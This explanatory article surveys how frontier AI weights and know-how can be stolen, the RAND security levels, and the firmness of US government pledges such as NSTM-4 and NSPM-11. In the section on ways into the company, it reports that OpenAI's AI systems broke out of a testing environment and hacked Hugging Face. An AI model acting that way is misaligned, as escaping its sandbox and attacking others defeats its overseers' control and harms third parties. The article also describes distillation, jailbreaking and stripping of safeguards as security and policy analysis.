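# Government Commitments to Protect AI Models and Know-How from Theft

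## What can be stolen from an AI developer, and by what routes

Government commitments to protect AI models from theft are public promises by states to act against the copying of advanced AI systems and of the knowledge needed to build them. They range from sharing intelligence with developers to sanctioning firms that copy the developers' models. The developers are mostly private companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. They most want to protect their frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Theft here can mean copying the file that holds a model, taking unpublished knowledge of how to build one, or training an imitation on the answers that a model gives to the public. A commitment that deters one of these acts may have no effect on another.

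### What a thief gains

A frontier model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer program adjusts the weights until the model predicts text or solves problems well. Whoever holds the finished file can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US research organisation RAND, compares the costs of training and running a model. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the design that specifies how the weights are used, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

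A thief can also remove the safeguards the developer added to make the model refuse dangerous requests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares a stolen model in this respect to an open-weight model, which the developer publishes for anyone to download. But a thief faces none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain a legitimate company.

Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones, so a thief who takes a model already on sale gains a lead of only months over what anyone can download for free. An unreleased model is worth more. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that these internal models, above all the ones that help with AI research, are the most valuable target for China. The *SL5 Standard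 for AI Security* (2026), a proposed set of protections against the most capable states, starts from a similar scenario, in which a company is close to automating its own research and its best models create more value inside the company than they would by serving customers.

Know-how is unpublished knowledge of how to build a model, such as training methods, design details and ways of preparing data. RAND's companion study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "algorithmic insights" for much the same thing. The pace of progress gives an idea of the value of know-how. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved, about every eight months, the computing power that a language model needed for a given level of performance.

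Stolen weights give the thief one model that is ready to run, while stolen know-how can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided they have the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. A rival who stole this technique before it was published would have had no model to deploy, but every language model they later trained would have been more usable. A rival without a data centre could have done little with the technique except sell it.

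Lawyers usually treat know-how as a kind of trade secret, which US federal law defines roughly as information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Trade secrets can presumably also include things other than know-how, such as an unpublished weight file. Know-how may lose the protection if its owner does not keep it secret, for example when a company lets its staff describe a training method at conferences.

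### Ways into the company

Nevo and colleagues drew on interviews with about thirty specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies to list 38 ways to get at a weight file and estimate how likely each was to work for attackers of different strengths. The estimates are more useful as a ranking than as probabilities, because they assume a single attempt on an average technology company with only basic defences and count any real step towards the weights as a success, even if the thief is still several steps short.

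The most familiar route is network intrusion. An attacker gets in by tricking an employee into giving up a password or by exploiting a software flaw, then moves from machine to machine until they reach a server that holds the weights, and sends the file out. Tricking the employee is relatively easy. The specialists gave even an amateur a 40 to 60 per cent chance of doing it, and a criminal syndicate more than 80 per cent. States have a larger supply of zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. For an attack that uses zero-days at scale, the specialists gave criminals a 20 to 40 per cent chance and a routine operation by a leading state service 60 to 80 per cent. An attacker can also look for a second copy of the weights that a research team left somewhere less secure, or plant malicious code in a free software package that AI developers build on.

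An intruder can now be an AI system. In July 2026, OpenAI's own systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026). Even the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* leaves defences specific to misaligned AI (systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend) to a later revision.

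Frontier model weights run to terabytes, which gives defenders some natural advantage in stopping a thief from transferring them out. If a server's connection were physically limited to one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file would take 23 days to transfer, and the developer might detect the theft in that time. RAND's specialists argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they would fail to stop a thief and would badly hamper legitimate work.

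Insiders already have access that an outside intruder must gain. An employee may steal out of grievance or for money, or a foreign intelligence service may blackmail an employee or get its own candidate hired. The specialists whom Nevo and colleagues consulted broadly agreed that this threat was serious but disagreed about how to address it. Some insisted that a company cannot secure its model weights without limiting access to perhaps a few dozen people at most, while others called such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

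Know-how leaks mainly through people. Limiting how much data can leave a server does not protect a secret that fits into a few sentences. The experts convened by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ranked human sources as their top concern. Much of what they feared can happen without a spy, as when a researcher says too much at a party or in a conference talk, or leaves for another employer. An internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase can also leak restricted work by showing it to staff who have no permission to see it.

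Tampering with hardware or premises is harder to judge, and the specialists disagreed about it more than about ordinary hacking. It includes walking into a data centre, compromising equipment before the company buys it, and reading the electromagnetic signals that computers give off. Some of these attacks are cheap. Nevo and colleagues mention a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Other attacks, such as an armed break-in, would be attempted only by a state. Know-how can also be stolen in any home, café or conference hall where a researcher opens a laptop, since a glance at the screen may be enough.

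Most of the study's conclusions about state attackers assume a foreign government working in secret. Nevo and colleagues warn that a developer will have a much harder time in a country whose intelligence services use their powers against organisations on their own soil. This matters for any company that places a copy of its weights in a data centre abroad.

### Distillation

Distillation requires no break-in. The copier uses the model as a customer does, through a website or an API (a connection that lets one program query another), and trains a second model on the answers. Engineers call the model that answers the "teacher" and the one that learns the "student". The procedure runs roughly like this:

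1. The copier picks a student that already handles language, often an open-weight model.
2. They write or generate a large number of prompts in the areas where they want the student to improve, for example programming problems.
3. They send the prompts to the teacher, store the answers, and throw out bad ones, such as code that does not run.
4. They train the student on the remaining pairs of prompt and answer, adjusting its weights so that the teacher's answers become more probable.

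In its simplest form the fourth step minimises the quantity

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ prompts, $y_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$ in the teacher's answer to that prompt, $T_i$ is the length of the answer, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with weights $\theta$, assigns to that token given the prompt and the answer so far. The quantity falls as the student assigns higher probability to the teacher's answers.

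The result is an approximation because the formula does not include the teacher's weights. The copier sees only a finite sample of the teacher's behaviour, and anything the prompts did not elicit does not transfer. The teacher computes a probability for every possible next token, but most interfaces return only the chosen words, so the copier does not receive much of that information. The student may be smaller than the teacher, and it learns the teacher's mistakes along with its skills. A copied weight file, by contrast, is exactly the same model, including abilities that nobody has tested.

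An approximate copy of a model can still be very useful. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used distillation to pass the reasoning ability of its own R1 model to smaller models that are cheaper to run. The Cipher Brief cites that work as a sign of what the firm could do with a stolen American model, and mentions claims that DeepSeek had already trained its V3 model on ChatGPT's output. A thief who stole a model's weights could then distil it without time pressure, and the developer could not stop this by closing an account.

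In 2024 RAND's specialists rated distillation among the harder routes, giving a criminal syndicate a 20 to 40 per cent chance of success and a top-priority state operation 40 to 60 per cent. Nevo and colleagues warned that this rating could change very rapidly, and it now looks dated. By April 2026 the White House science office was using the term "adversarial distillation" for large-scale copying of this kind, done by deception and without permission. Whether the practice is illegal remains in dispute. A developer can limit each account's queries, but the copier can open more accounts, and the developer cannot block the route completely without also cutting off its customers.

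### RAND's five security levels

Policymakers mostly use a scale from Nevo and colleagues to specify how well a company should guard its weights. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, which the study defines by the people, time and money used in a single operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Scale of one operation | Examples from RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
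| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on staff devices; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Staff reach the weights only through software that resists copying; two independent layers of defence |
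| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on the rate at which data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, methods years ahead of public knowledge | Weights in storage on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

The definition of SL5, the highest security level, is more tentative than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas one "could plausibly" claim that an SL5 system thwarts most of them. A promise of SL5 protection is therefore not a guarantee against theft.

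The scale covers weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for know-how against the same five attackers. Its upper levels interfere more with daily work, through isolated facilities, intensive vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel. A company might sensibly aim for the fourth level on one scale and the second on the other, so "level 4" alone doesn't show whether the company is protecting weights or know-how. Neither scale does much about distillation, because a model still sends out answers even when its weights are perfectly secure. However, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists outputs that a rival could use for distillation among the assets to protect.

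Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Part of the difficulty is technical, because customers reach commercial models over the internet. Nevo and colleagues judged that no combination of off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Somebody would first have to develop new equipment, such as a sealed hardware module that runs a model without releasing its weights. The other obstacles have more to do with the limits of a private company. It has no access to classified intelligence about who is targeting it, as Bengio and colleagues note, and it cannot easily rehearse attacks that only a state can mount. It also cannot readily justify to its investors a defence that costs more than the company would lose from a theft, even if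 the country would lose far more.

Not all the specialists agreed. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker. Others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, in which case government help could at best delay it.

Newer assessments have kept the same outline and added timelines. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and active state support. These are expert estimates, and they are not independent of the 2024 study, because Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both. Lahav also co-founded Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and governments and could profit from the paper's advice, as the paper discloses.

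Anthropic's security standard for its more capable models, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers theft by criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. This is close to SL3. Anthropic left theft by state-level attackers to a higher standard that it expected to need later. Bengio and colleagues found that some developers commit to resisting crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment.

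### The public record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but some weights had leaked before then. The file for Meta's original Llama model leaked in March 2023, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, and in January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed a leak of one of its models. Nevo and colleagues count these as one case, "and arguably two", of an irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Bengio and colleagues presumably exclude them because a leak by someone who already had the file is different from a break-in.

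Losses of know-how are better documented. In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of its system designs. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. Attackers have also gained access to the email systems of Microsoft, a leading AI company.

The lack of a confirmed weight theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a thief could take and misuse weights without anyone knowing, as SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024. State-backed intruders often go undetected in a network for years. Many of the national security experts who spoke to Nevo and colleagues said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that discovers a theft may prefer to keep it from customers and investors, and a government may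 keep quiet to protect its source.

The absence of reported thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened if most thefts would go undiscovered. Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially puts the chance that a state has copied a frontier model at 30 per cent, and thinks that one such theft in ten would come to light. Finding no report should lower that estimate only to about 28 per cent (0.27 divided by 0.97). If nine in ten would come to light, it should fall to about 4 per cent. The size of the change depends almost entirely on the rate of discovery, which nobody outside the intelligence services can know and which surely differs between thieves. A criminal who posted or sold a frontier model would reveal the theft, whereas a state that ran its copy on its own servers, for its own purposes, would leave very little for the public to find.

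## How to read a government pledge clause by clause

A pledge is any public statement by a government of what it will do, whether in a law, order, memorandum or agreement. A firm pledge specifies who must act, what they must do and by when, and leaves little discretion. An open-ended pledge leaves the action, the timing or both to be decided later. Texts often mix the two in a single sentence, so grading each clause makes more sense than calling a whole document firm or open-ended.

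Press reports and officials' remarks are poor substitutes for the text of a pledge. In April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued NSTM-4, a memorandum on adversarial distillation. An Associated Press story in Newsday described the administration as "vowing to crack down" on foreign companies. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, wrote on X that "We will be taking action", as MeriTalk reported. The closest the memorandum comes is a promise to "explore a range of measures", which officials could keep without taking any.

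### Eight questions

The questions apply to the operative part of a text, meaning the sentences that assign someone a task. A reader can usually skip the opening passages about national leadership and the seriousness of the threat, but not the definitions and general provisions at the end, because these often change the answers.

1. Who must act? Congress or a journalist can ask a named official what they did. "The government" leaves every department free to assume that another one has the job, and a list of agencies with no lead has the same defect to a lesser degree.
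2. What does the verb require? "Shall" and "will" bind the actor, while "may" does not. The main verb then shows how much the actor has to do, so "shall consider" binds an official only to think. One test is to imagine an auditor with access to every file. The auditor could establish whether an agency had published a standard, but almost any meeting would count as exploring one.
3. Which asset and which route of theft does the text cover? The asset may be model weights, know-how or the abilities that a model reveals in its answers. The route may be a break-in, an insider or distillation.
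4. By when? American drafters usually count deadlines in days from signature. If a duty applies "on an ongoing basis", there is no day on which anyone can say that the agency missed it.
5. With what money? The text may give a sum or point to an existing budget. The standard phrase "subject to the availability of appropriations" means that agencies need do the work only so far as Congress has voted money for it.
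6. Who checks? Some texts require a report to a superior, to a legislature or to the public. Outsiders learn little from a private report to a superior.
7. What follows from failure? A court order, a loss of funds and a duty to explain are all possible, but many texts contain nothing of the kind.
8. How easily can the government withdraw the pledge? This depends mostly on the kind of document. A president can cancel a predecessor's memorandum alone, whereas only Congress can repeal a statute.

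Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "when practicable" can undo a firm answer to any of these questions, because they let the person under the duty decide whether to act. Strong answers to some questions also don't make up for a weak answer to another. For example, a pledge that covers only distillation doesn't help a developer who fears a break-in, even if it has a named agency, a date and a budget.

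### Two texts from 2026

Kratsios sent NSTM-4 to the heads of executive departments and agencies on 23 April 2026. It took effect when issued, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). Its core is a list of four things that "the Trump Administration will" do, which LatestLY's *US Flags Industrial-scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* reproduces in full. The administration will share information with US AI companies about foreign attempts at unauthorised, industrial-scale distillation, including the tactics and the actors. It will enable companies to coordinate better against such attacks. It will work with industry to develop best practices for identifying, mitigating and remediating them, and to build strong defences. It will also "explore a range of measures to hold foreign actors accountable".

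The second text is section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order about the use of AI by the military and the intelligence agencies. It gives a task to the Secretary of War (the head of the Pentagon), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs an AI Security Center. Within 120 days these four "shall develop partnerships" with companies that are "willing", with the aim of protecting the country's "most cutting-edge AI technologies". The partnerships "may include" six kinds of help:

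- sharing threat intelligence
- joint red-team exercises, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses
- assistance with vetting staff
- joint security research that companies cannot undertake alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support similar to what defence contractors receive

| Question | NSTM-4 | NSPM-11, section 4(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | "The Trump Administration"; no particular agency | Four officials, with no lead among them |
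| What does the verb require? | Share information; enable coordination; develop best practices; explore measures | Develop partnerships; all six kinds of help are optional |
| Which asset and route? | Model abilities, through distillation that is foreign, unauthorised and on an industrial scale | "Most cutting-edge AI technologies", by any route, including distillation |
| By when? | No date | Within 120 days, by 3 October 2026 |
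| With what money? | No sum | No sum; subject to the availability of appropriations |
| Who checks? | No report or review | Consultation with the president's science adviser; no report |
| What follows from failure? | No stated consequence | No stated consequence; no enforceable right for outsiders |
| How easily can the government withdraw it? | By a new memorandum from the science office | By a new memorandum from this president or a later one |

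### NSTM-4: four undertakings on distillation

The commitment to share information is the firmest of the four because it specifies what the information should cover. An auditor could check whether briefings took place and whether they covered tactics and actors. But a single briefing to a few companies, at any time, would fulfill the commitment.

The memorandum's pledge to enable companies to coordinate specifies a result but not who should bring it about. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* identifies the main obstacle as uncertainty about what competitors may tell each other under antitrust law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce that uncertainty by issuing guidance, but the pledge assigns no task to either. The work on best practices should at least produce a document, though it has no deadline and companies don't have to follow it.

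The fourth undertaking specifies neither an action nor a date. It does not list the measures in the "range", which could run from a diplomatic protest to freezing a company's property. The word "accountable" is also vague, since publicly naming a company might count. Just Security calls the language "deliberately open-ended" and defends it, arguing that a government gains leverage from a penalty it can still withhold. It also acknowledges that the memorandum does not yet impose any penalties.

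The cybersecurity writer Uren (2026) was less impressed. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren described the four steps as reasonable and likely to make some difference, but compared them to the ineffective measures the United States had used through twenty years of Chinese intellectual property theft. Uren also pointed out that the memorandum contains nothing about tightening export restrictions on advanced chips, which Uren considers the government's most effective tool. The eight questions cover only what a pledge says, so to find an omission like this, a reader has to compare the text with a list of what the government could have promised.

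The science office's previous memorandum in the series, NSTM-3, which concerns nuclear reactors in space, was far more specific than NSTM-4. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the office gave separate jobs to NASA, the Pentagon and the Energy Department. NASA was to start a programme to launch a lunar reactor by 2030 and narrow the field to two designs at most within a year. The reactor had to supply at least 20 kilowatts and run for five years on the Moon. The office also required fixed-price contracts and gave itself 90 days to produce a roadmap of obstacles. The comparison is not quite fair, because NSTM-3 carries out an executive order that had already set ambitious goals and timelines, and there was no such order on distillation. Still, being a memorandum doesn't explain why NSTM-4 has no assigned agency, date or deliverable.

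NSTM-4 also covers less than some readers assumed. All four undertakings concern copying models by querying them through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, which hide who the customer is, and by jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that a model ignores its restrictions. None covers theft of the weights, or an employee who leaves with unpublished training methods. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described different conduct, in which foreign entities were "cracking into the United States's networks" to extract frontier models.

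The day before NSTM-4 appeared, Toner (2026) warned against treating distillation as the whole problem in written testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Toner pointed out that US AI companies are also vulnerable to intrusions and insiders, through which Chinese companies could acquire "algorithmic secrets", training data and hardware designs. A developer that found an intruder on the server holding its weights could ask the government for help, and might well get it, but could not cite any line of NSTM-4 to support the request.

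The promise covers only some distillation. The administration undertakes to share information about attempts by "foreign actors" that are both unauthorised and "industrial-scale", but it sets no threshold for "industrial-scale". The promise would not cover a domestic rival that trained on a competitor's answers, or, presumably, a foreign laboratory that used a few hundred accounts carefully. The administration also acknowledged in the memorandum that distillation has legitimate uses, such as making smaller models. Officials must therefore decide case by case which copying the promise covers.

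### NSPM-11: a fixed date for partnerships of unspecified content

Section 4(c) makes the process mandatory, because it states that four officials "shall" act within 120 days. The memorandum is dated 5 June 2026, so the deadline was 3 October. The section doesn't require an announcement, so the officials could have met or missed the deadline without the public finding out.

The section specifies almost nothing about what the officials have to produce. The six kinds of help follow the words "may include", so an agency can offer all of them, one of them or something else. Two agreements to hold a quarterly telephone call would arguably satisfy the section, as would a programme that gave every leading developer classified warnings, vetted its staff and paid for new security hardware.

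The list is still well aimed. Threat intelligence, joint exercises and shared research quite directly address the limits that keep a private company from defending itself against a capable state. But a developer setting next year's security budget could not count on any of them. Press coverage can obscure this. Government Executive (2026) reported that the memorandum directs agencies to work with industry on securing the infrastructure behind frontier AI, including data centres, but in the text, data-centre security is one of the six optional items.

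The qualifier "willing" lets companies refuse a partnership and keep intelligence agencies out of their offices. It would also let the agencies blame a lack of volunteers if they had little to show by October. And since the section requires partnerships with willing companies but not with every willing company, a developer that wants help can't insist on it.

Section 4(c) covers a much broader range of assets and routes of theft than NSTM-4. The partnerships should help to secure technologies "including from malicious distillation attacks", which makes distillation one example among others. The clause clearly covers weight theft. It probably covers know-how too, since there would be little reason to vet staff if the only danger came from outside. Its weakness is that "most cutting-edge AI technologies" is undefined, so an agency that protected only chips could say it had complied. The memorandum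 defines "AI technology stack" elsewhere as everything from chips and data to models and applications, but section 4(c) does not use that term.

For the partnerships, the four officials need only consult the president's science adviser. Other parts of the same memorandum set stricter checks. An agency head who grants a company an exception to the memorandum's contracting rules must report it in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The officials who write a joint strategy on AI risk must submit it to four senior officials for review.

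The penalties for failure are also uneven. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but an agency that forms no partnerships faces no penalty. The president can dismiss an official who ignores the order, but no one outside the government can enforce it, because a standard closing clause denies outsiders any legal right to have it carried out.

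A classified annex, due within 90 days of signature, may contain firmer instructions. Officials would have to follow them, but a developer has no reason to rely on instructions it has never seen.

### Two earlier texts

Of the four texts, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, has the clearest answer to the question about assets. President Biden signed it on 24 October 2024. It coined the term "critical technical artifacts" for information that would substantially lower the cost of recreating or using a model's capabilities. The definition expressly includes model weights and, in some cases, training data and code. To protect know-how, another clause required the committee that reviews foreign investments to consider, "as appropriate", whether a deal would give foreign actors access to proprietary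 training techniques or algorithmic improvements. NSM-25 lists cyber espionage, insiders, research collaborations and investment schemes as ways in which foreign states have taken American research, but it does not mention distillation.

The section of NSM-25 on foreign intelligence threats sets firm requirements for work inside the government. Within 90 days, White House and intelligence staff had to review the country's intelligence priorities and recommend how to better detect threats to the AI industry. Within 180 days, the office of the Director of National Intelligence had to list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain. Agencies then had to take "all steps, as appropriate" to reduce those risks, but the words "as appropriate" leave every step to their judgement.

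Companies got much less from that section. It set a US policy of providing "appropriate Government assistance" to organisations outside government "as necessary", but named no agency or date. GovCIO Media's *New White House Memo Directs National Security Agencies on AI* reported an instruction to give developers "timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information", but the closest clause in the published text directs agencies to issue general guidance on AI vulnerabilities and threats, "where appropriate". The classified annex to NSM-25 may have gone further.

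NSM-25 provided a stronger check on compliance than section 4(c). The heads of seven departments and agencies had to send the president a detailed account of what they had done, first within 270 days and then every year for at least five years. The reports might not have become public, but an agency that had done nothing would have had to say so in writing.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) is weaker in form because its promises appear under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions". One recommendation is that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and intelligence agencies "collaborate with leading American AI developers" so that companies can protect their innovations from "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others". This covers the ordinary ways of stealing model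 weights and know-how, which NSTM-4 leaves out, but it has no deadline, funding or reporting requirement.

Two other passages of the plan are less relevant to model theft than they may sound. One recommends a centre for sharing intelligence about AI security threats among "critical infrastructure sectors", but it's unclear whether those sectors would include AI developers. The other recommends technical standards for data centres that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", roughly the attackers that RAND's highest security level, SL5, is meant to withstand. The heading restricts these data centres to military and intelligence use. A commercial developer would benefit only if it adopted the standards for its own buildings, either on its own initiative or because the government paid it to.

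Bullock (2025) wrote in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, when the plan came out, that its value would depend on later executive orders and on what agencies did. Less than a year later, section 4(c) of NSPM-11 ordered something very like the collaboration with developers that the plan had recommended, and set a deadline for it. An open-ended text can therefore be an early version of a firmer one, and it would have been a mistake to dismiss the plan in 2025 just because it wasn't binding.

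### How one president cancels another's pledge

In a single sentence, Section 3(f) of NSPM-11 "hereby rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The White House needed no vote, notice period or public explanation to do this.

NSM-25 had been in a weak position well before that. Biden signed it less than three months before leaving office, and both deadlines in its section on foreign intelligence threats fell under the next president. The first, at 90 days, came on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump's inauguration. By the time of the AI Action Plan, Trump had also rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI, from which NSM-25 took some of its definitions. NSM-25 provided for at least five years of annual reports, but only the first round, in July 2025, had fallen due before the repeal.

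NSPM-11 keeps less of its predecessor than the word "replaces" suggests. It has no equivalent of the definition that covered model weights, the list of weak points in the AI supply chain or the yearly account of progress. Instead, it offers developers the prospect of partnerships by a fixed date and explicitly mentions distillation. Some of the older duties may have survived because they had a second legal basis. For example, the instruction to the committee on foreign investment built on a 2022 executive order, which section 3(f) does not mention.

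This president or the next could cancel NSPM-11 in the same way. That would end the duty to develop partnerships, but it would not automatically end a contract that an agency had already signed with a company, or undo security work at a data centre. A developer that wants lasting help under section 4(c) therefore has good reason to get a signed agreement while the memorandum is in force.

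## Helping companies defend themselves

Companies can already buy some version of most of the help NSPM-11 offers, since security firms sell threat reports, background checks and simulated attacks. A pledge of assistance therefore has to be judged by whether it gives developers help they cannot buy, and whether that help reaches the people who guard the model weights.

Governments may also have reason to subsidise security that companies could buy for themselves. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes the weak security of AI developers as a market failure. Developers are racing each other, and one that spent enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers would risk falling behind.

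Government assistance leaves the final decision on security with the company. A RAND report on the governance of frontier AI security describes a model that combines assistance with self-regulation, in which the government provides standards, intelligence and technical expertise, and companies decide what to do with them. The report also outlines stricter models, such as a government programme that authorises developers for federal use.

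### What only a government can supply

The case for government help is strongest for threat intelligence. A commercial supplier can describe attacks on its customers' networks, but an intelligence agency may know from intercepted messages that a foreign service has picked a target before anything happens on the target's network. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts sharing this knowledge first among the things the US government should do for AI companies.

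Agencies find it hard to share threat intelligence with companies because doing so may expose their sources. An agency can brief the few company employees who hold security clearances, but they then can't tell their colleagues why a server has to go offline. It can share only facts that expose no source, such as an internet address to block. Or it can publish a warning, which attackers can also read. NSPM-11 should at least increase the supply of intelligence, since it directs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collection on foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States. But that clause provides for sharing the findings only with "allies and partners", in a passage about diplomacy.

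A private background check covers court records, past employers and whatever is online, but not intelligence files, which might show that a job candidate has met a foreign intelligence officer. The government could check names against those files, or sponsor some employees for full clearances, although it normally grants clearances only to people who need classified information for their work. If a check turned something up, the agency might refuse to explain, and the company would have to decide about a researcher knowing only whether they had passed. Employees would also risk having their personal information stolen. In 2015 the US government disclosed that intruders had stolen background-investigation records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office.

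Joint attack exercises are most useful when the government's testers have capabilities that private testers lack, such as a stock of undisclosed software flaws or experience tampering with equipment before delivery. A written agreement would set out which systems they may touch. The NSA is a slightly awkward partner because it defends American networks and also breaks into foreign ones, and knowing about a flaw in a widely used product helps with both. A developer would be wise to insist that the testers report every flaw they find.

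The government can support security research with money, long-term commitment and classified knowledge of how attacks work. IFP has published a plan by contributors to the RAND study that defined the security levels. It proposes a national "sprint" towards SL5, the highest level, covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities, which would give the government and industry the option of SL5 protection. Companies might receive the results as published designs, as products from suppliers, or through joint projects with the Energy Department's national laboratories, which is presumably why NSPM-11 includes the Secretary of Energy. This research is unlikely to produce much within 120 days.

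The government has decades of experience in housing classified computers, and two other clauses of NSPM-11 could help it share some of that experience with companies that run data centres. One orders a plan for high-security computing facilities, and the other orders "baseline AI security practices". Both are for the national security agencies' own use, but a company could copy the baseline once officials publish it. IFP also proposes "Special Compute Zones", in which companies could quickly build computing clusters of at least five gigawatts. The government could ask for much stronger security in return for speeding up construction on that scale.

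The sixth kind of help in NSPM-11 is technical support like that which defence contractors already receive. The NSA gives companies that work for the Pentagon free threat reports, scans for weaknesses visible from the internet, and a filter that blocks connections to known malicious sites, among other services. A developer with a Pentagon contract may qualify for these without a new partnership. The filter and scans are a great help to a small parts supplier, but a frontier developer probably has equivalents already.

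Support that depends on a contract can end when the contract does. But exceptions to NSPM-11's contracting rules can last up to a year, and threat-intelligence sharing is one of the permitted grounds, so an agency could keep warning a developer it no longer buys from. This scenario is realistic. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Pentagon has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, in which the administration has sought to designate the company a "supply chain risk".

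Most of this help is aimed at break-ins and insiders. Against distillation, a developer mostly needs to know who its customers really are.

### Delivery, and the advisory of September 2026

It is unclear whether any partnerships under section 4(c) were in place when the 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. A company that receives classified warnings has good reasons to keep quiet, so silence is not evidence that the four officials missed the deadline. A congressional committee could settle the question by asking how many companies had signed up, which of the six kinds of help each had received, and whether any had learned something that was not already public.

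Two other developments from the same months do not fulfil section 4(c), which concerns what agencies will do for companies. On 30 September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. It centres on independent audits and internal controls, which are the companies' own responsibility. Separately, a June executive order told the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. This could close some of the security holes that thieves use, but the order gives the clearinghouse no role in warning developers about thieves.

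The public product is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation* (2026), a joint advisory that NSA, CISA and the FBI issued on 8 September. (CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which looks after civilian networks.) The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024 from four families of American models: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

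| Company | Period | American models queried | Models trained or abilities sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve, from all four families | R1 and V3; reasoning, legal work, acting as an agent |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Eighteen, from all four families | Kimi-K2 and Kimi-K3; software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Qwen; software engineering, customer service |
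| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | M2; step-by-step reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT models | Step 4; coding, acting as an agent |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

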